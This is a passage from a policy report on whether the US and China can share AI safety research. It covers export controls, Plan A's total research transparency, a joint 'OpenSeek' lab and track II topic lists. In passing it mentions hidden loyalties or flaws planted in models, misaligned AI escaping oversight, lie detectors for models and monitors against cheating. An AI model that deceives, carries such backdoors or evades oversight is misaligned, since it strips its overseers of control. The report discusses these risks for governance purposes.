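House Republicans tried to use research funding instead. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal grants to scientists who had recently worked with certain Chinese organizations. The House included it in its version of the annual defense bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. Even so, the studies of the China Initiative suggest that such a threat can make scientists stop working with Chinese colleagues before any law requires it.

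Washington has also narrowed its official scientific cooperation with China. In December 2024, the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement for five years but limited it to basic research. The United States excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The agreement still supports joint work on subjects such as earthquakes, but not AI safety research between American and Chinese agencies.

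The newest restrictions apply to hardware. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The United States also signed an AI supply chain agreement with nine other countries. Neither measure stops anyone from publishing research, but researchers in China with less computing power will find it harder to repeat American experiments on large models.

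### Limits on the Chinese side

China restricts people and data more than papers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. This was guidance, not a published law, so outsiders can't tell how many people it covers or whether it still applies. Researchers who follow it can read American papers and write to American colleagues, but they miss informal conversations in person.

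China's Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules require Chinese organizations to undergo a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. Officials decide which data is important, and records from a power grid or a hospital could well qualify. This would complicate the incident channel, because Chinese organizations might need approval before giving Americans the logs most useful for explaining an accident.

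China has also required licenses since 2020 to export certain AI techniques, such as those that personalize recommendations, and it added new AI export controls in the autumn of 2026. Both governments now restrict chips, money, travel or data but leave most safety papers open. The papers probably remain open because neither government has thought much about whether they are worth controlling, not because either decided to share them.

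### Why each government distrusts calls to slow down

Before the September summit, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), he wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and thought his own leadership and regulatory authority were protection enough. At the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent has defended the same policy on safety grounds, saying American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

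China is also suspicious of the United States. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September talks, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls. An editorial in China Daily, *US–China Dialogue and Cooperation on AI Help Manage Risks* (2026), accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports. *Foreign Ministry: The Two Sides Are in Communication About the Leaders' Meeting* (Zeng, 2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI when a reporter asked about the supply-chain agreement with nine countries.

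Each side has reason to be suspicious when the other proposes that everyone stop. The country that is ahead would be proposing to stay ahead, and the country that is behind may be hoping to catch up in secret.

On 8 December a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about a proposal from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei opposes a pause in AI development by the American industry alone but would support a verifiable global pause that included China. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the ministry had noted the remarks, but she neither endorsed nor rejected the proposal. She called for better measures against loss of control and for talks at the United Nations and other international bodies, according to Yicai's *Does China Support a Mechanism for Countries to Pause AI Development Together?* (2026). Her answer was consistent with the ministry's position in September, when it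 wanted the UN at the center of AI governance and said it was ready to continue its AI dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China to Maintain Communication with the US Through Government AI Dialogue* (2026).

Mao's reference to loss of control supports the case for sharing, since it is hard to argue that Beijing has no interest in a problem its own spokeswoman raises. But it is much easier for Beijing to call for measures against loss of control than to accept a foreign inspector.

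Sharing a safety method should cause less suspicion than asking for a pause, because the recipient doesn't have to slow its AI development. This is less true of methods that are expensive or make a model worse at other tasks. If an American agency urged Chinese companies to adopt refusal training that lowered their models' mathematics scores, the companies might reasonably question its motives.

### Total research transparency

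The most radical proposal is Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under it, the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together so that neither had to fear the other was cutting corners. To make this possible, they would open nearly all their research to each other and to everyone else.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes an arrangement in which everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design. Anyone could also run any experiment that a researcher could run, including experiments that train a model further. If people disliked something they found, the governments would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Only a few things would stay closed, mainly customer data and the model weights, which even the developers' own researchers could not view directly.

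The plan wouldn't need a separate decision on safety research, since both sides would see everything. It would also remove the need to define an alignment method.

Ajeya Cotra likes the idea because of her work at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. For a May 2026 report on loss-of-control risk, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show that every question was obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said they didn't use such designs. But it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process, so it had little chance of finding a danger it hadn't already imagined.

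The companies also decided what METR had to leave out. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the answers. When the rest of the field saw the results, people raised many points this group had missed. Cotra writes that under Plan A, outsiders could think aloud together from the first day. Checking whether a company obeyed a rule would be almost trivial because people could look, and researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to catch a violation. It would also be harder to build a secret loyalty into a model that a government or army depended on.

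All of this works only for research inside the shared system. A government that wanted to cheat would use an undeclared data center. Satellites can find the largest sites, as Epoch AI's study of the Huawei site shows, but a smaller one might escape notice. The openness would even help a cheater, since a secret project could start from both countries' best ideas and might need less computing power to get ahead. Plan A would therefore need a reliable way to count chips as well as access to research.

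Unlimited experiments could also leak what locking the weights is supposed to protect, because someone could use the results to distill a model. The system would therefore need limits on what each user could collect, which would make it somewhat less transparent.

Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. The United States would keep some of that lead because it would still have more computing power. But Aschenbrenner thought the technical secrets were worth more than the chips, and anyone who agrees with him will find the sacrifice absurd. Cotra expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access, which is the kind of system METR is trying to develop. China would be unlikely to accept an American auditor alone, so each side would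 need auditors whom the other trusted.

### One laboratory for two countries

A joint laboratory would share less with the world but more between the two governments. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a lab they call OpenSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the lab, which would hire the best researchers from both countries. It would train one basic model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

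Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing AI models to a treaty that limits AI. Countries that agree to build fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but countries that agree to build less AI give up medical discoveries and economic growth as well as weapons. A model can be copied, so the leading country can share it without losing it.

Nobody would need to check either country for secret projects as long as OpenSeek stayed ahead of them all. Chinese and American engineers would also work in the same building, so neither side could easily share a method without the tacit knowledge needed to make it work.

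It would be hard to know whether OpenSeek was still ahead, because public tests cover only models that developers have released, not secret ones. Each country's engineers could also take home what they learned and use it to improve a national project. Goldstein and Salib would make this harder by putting most public money and chips into the joint laboratory, but Google, Anthropic and Alibaba would still have good reasons to overtake it.

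Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to split the computing power that runs the models roughly in half. Freedom Frequency estimates the American advantage at about seven to one. If that is right and the split covered everything, the United States would give up three-sevenths of its computing power. An administration that has just restricted rented chips seems unlikely to agree.

The plan might still be good for safety. If the two countries weren't racing, they could take longer over each model, and Goldstein and Salib expect them to put more effort into keeping it under control. But both versions would come from the same basic model. If that model had a hidden flaw that survived the later training, both countries' systems would have it, and there would be no independently built rival model to compare them with.

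### A list of safer subjects

A more modest approach is to choose subjects that two rivals can discuss without giving much away. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) lists such subjects for unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. The list is meant to avoid revealing know-how that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or information about how capable a country's systems already are, which might embolden a rival or help it decide where to attack.

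Their list includes ways to organize risk assessments and outside audits, lessons from each country's regulations, and limits that no developer should cross. On technical subjects, they would discuss how to stop models from seeking too much influence, how to keep several AI systems safe when they interact, and how to detect hazardous behavior. They would even exchange technical details of tests for abilities that could help a misaligned AI escape oversight. They are more careful about RLHF, and note that safety-motivated work on interpretability seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

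Limiting the topics of discussion doesn't by itself prevent leaks. A participant who explains what kinds of research a company is funding may reveal what its models can already do. Another might reveal this on purpose, hoping to build trust. Guest and Williams also leave open how much risk is worth taking to prevent an accident, which a government would most need to know.

A meeting of this kind also can't show that either side has brought its best work. That matters less for a safety method than for a promise to stop building AI. Chinese engineers who receive a lie detector can try it on their own models, and if it catches lies they had missed, it is useful even if the Americans have a better one. But the engineers can't test a claim that the Americans have disclosed every serious failure known to them.

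Detecting hazardous behavior, one entry on the list, now looks riskier to discuss than it did in May 2024. Guest and Williams counted it among the methods that do little for capability, but Alibaba's monitor against cheating has since made a model better at programming. Two delegations could still discuss such monitors, but each would have to assume that the other might use what it learned to train its own models.
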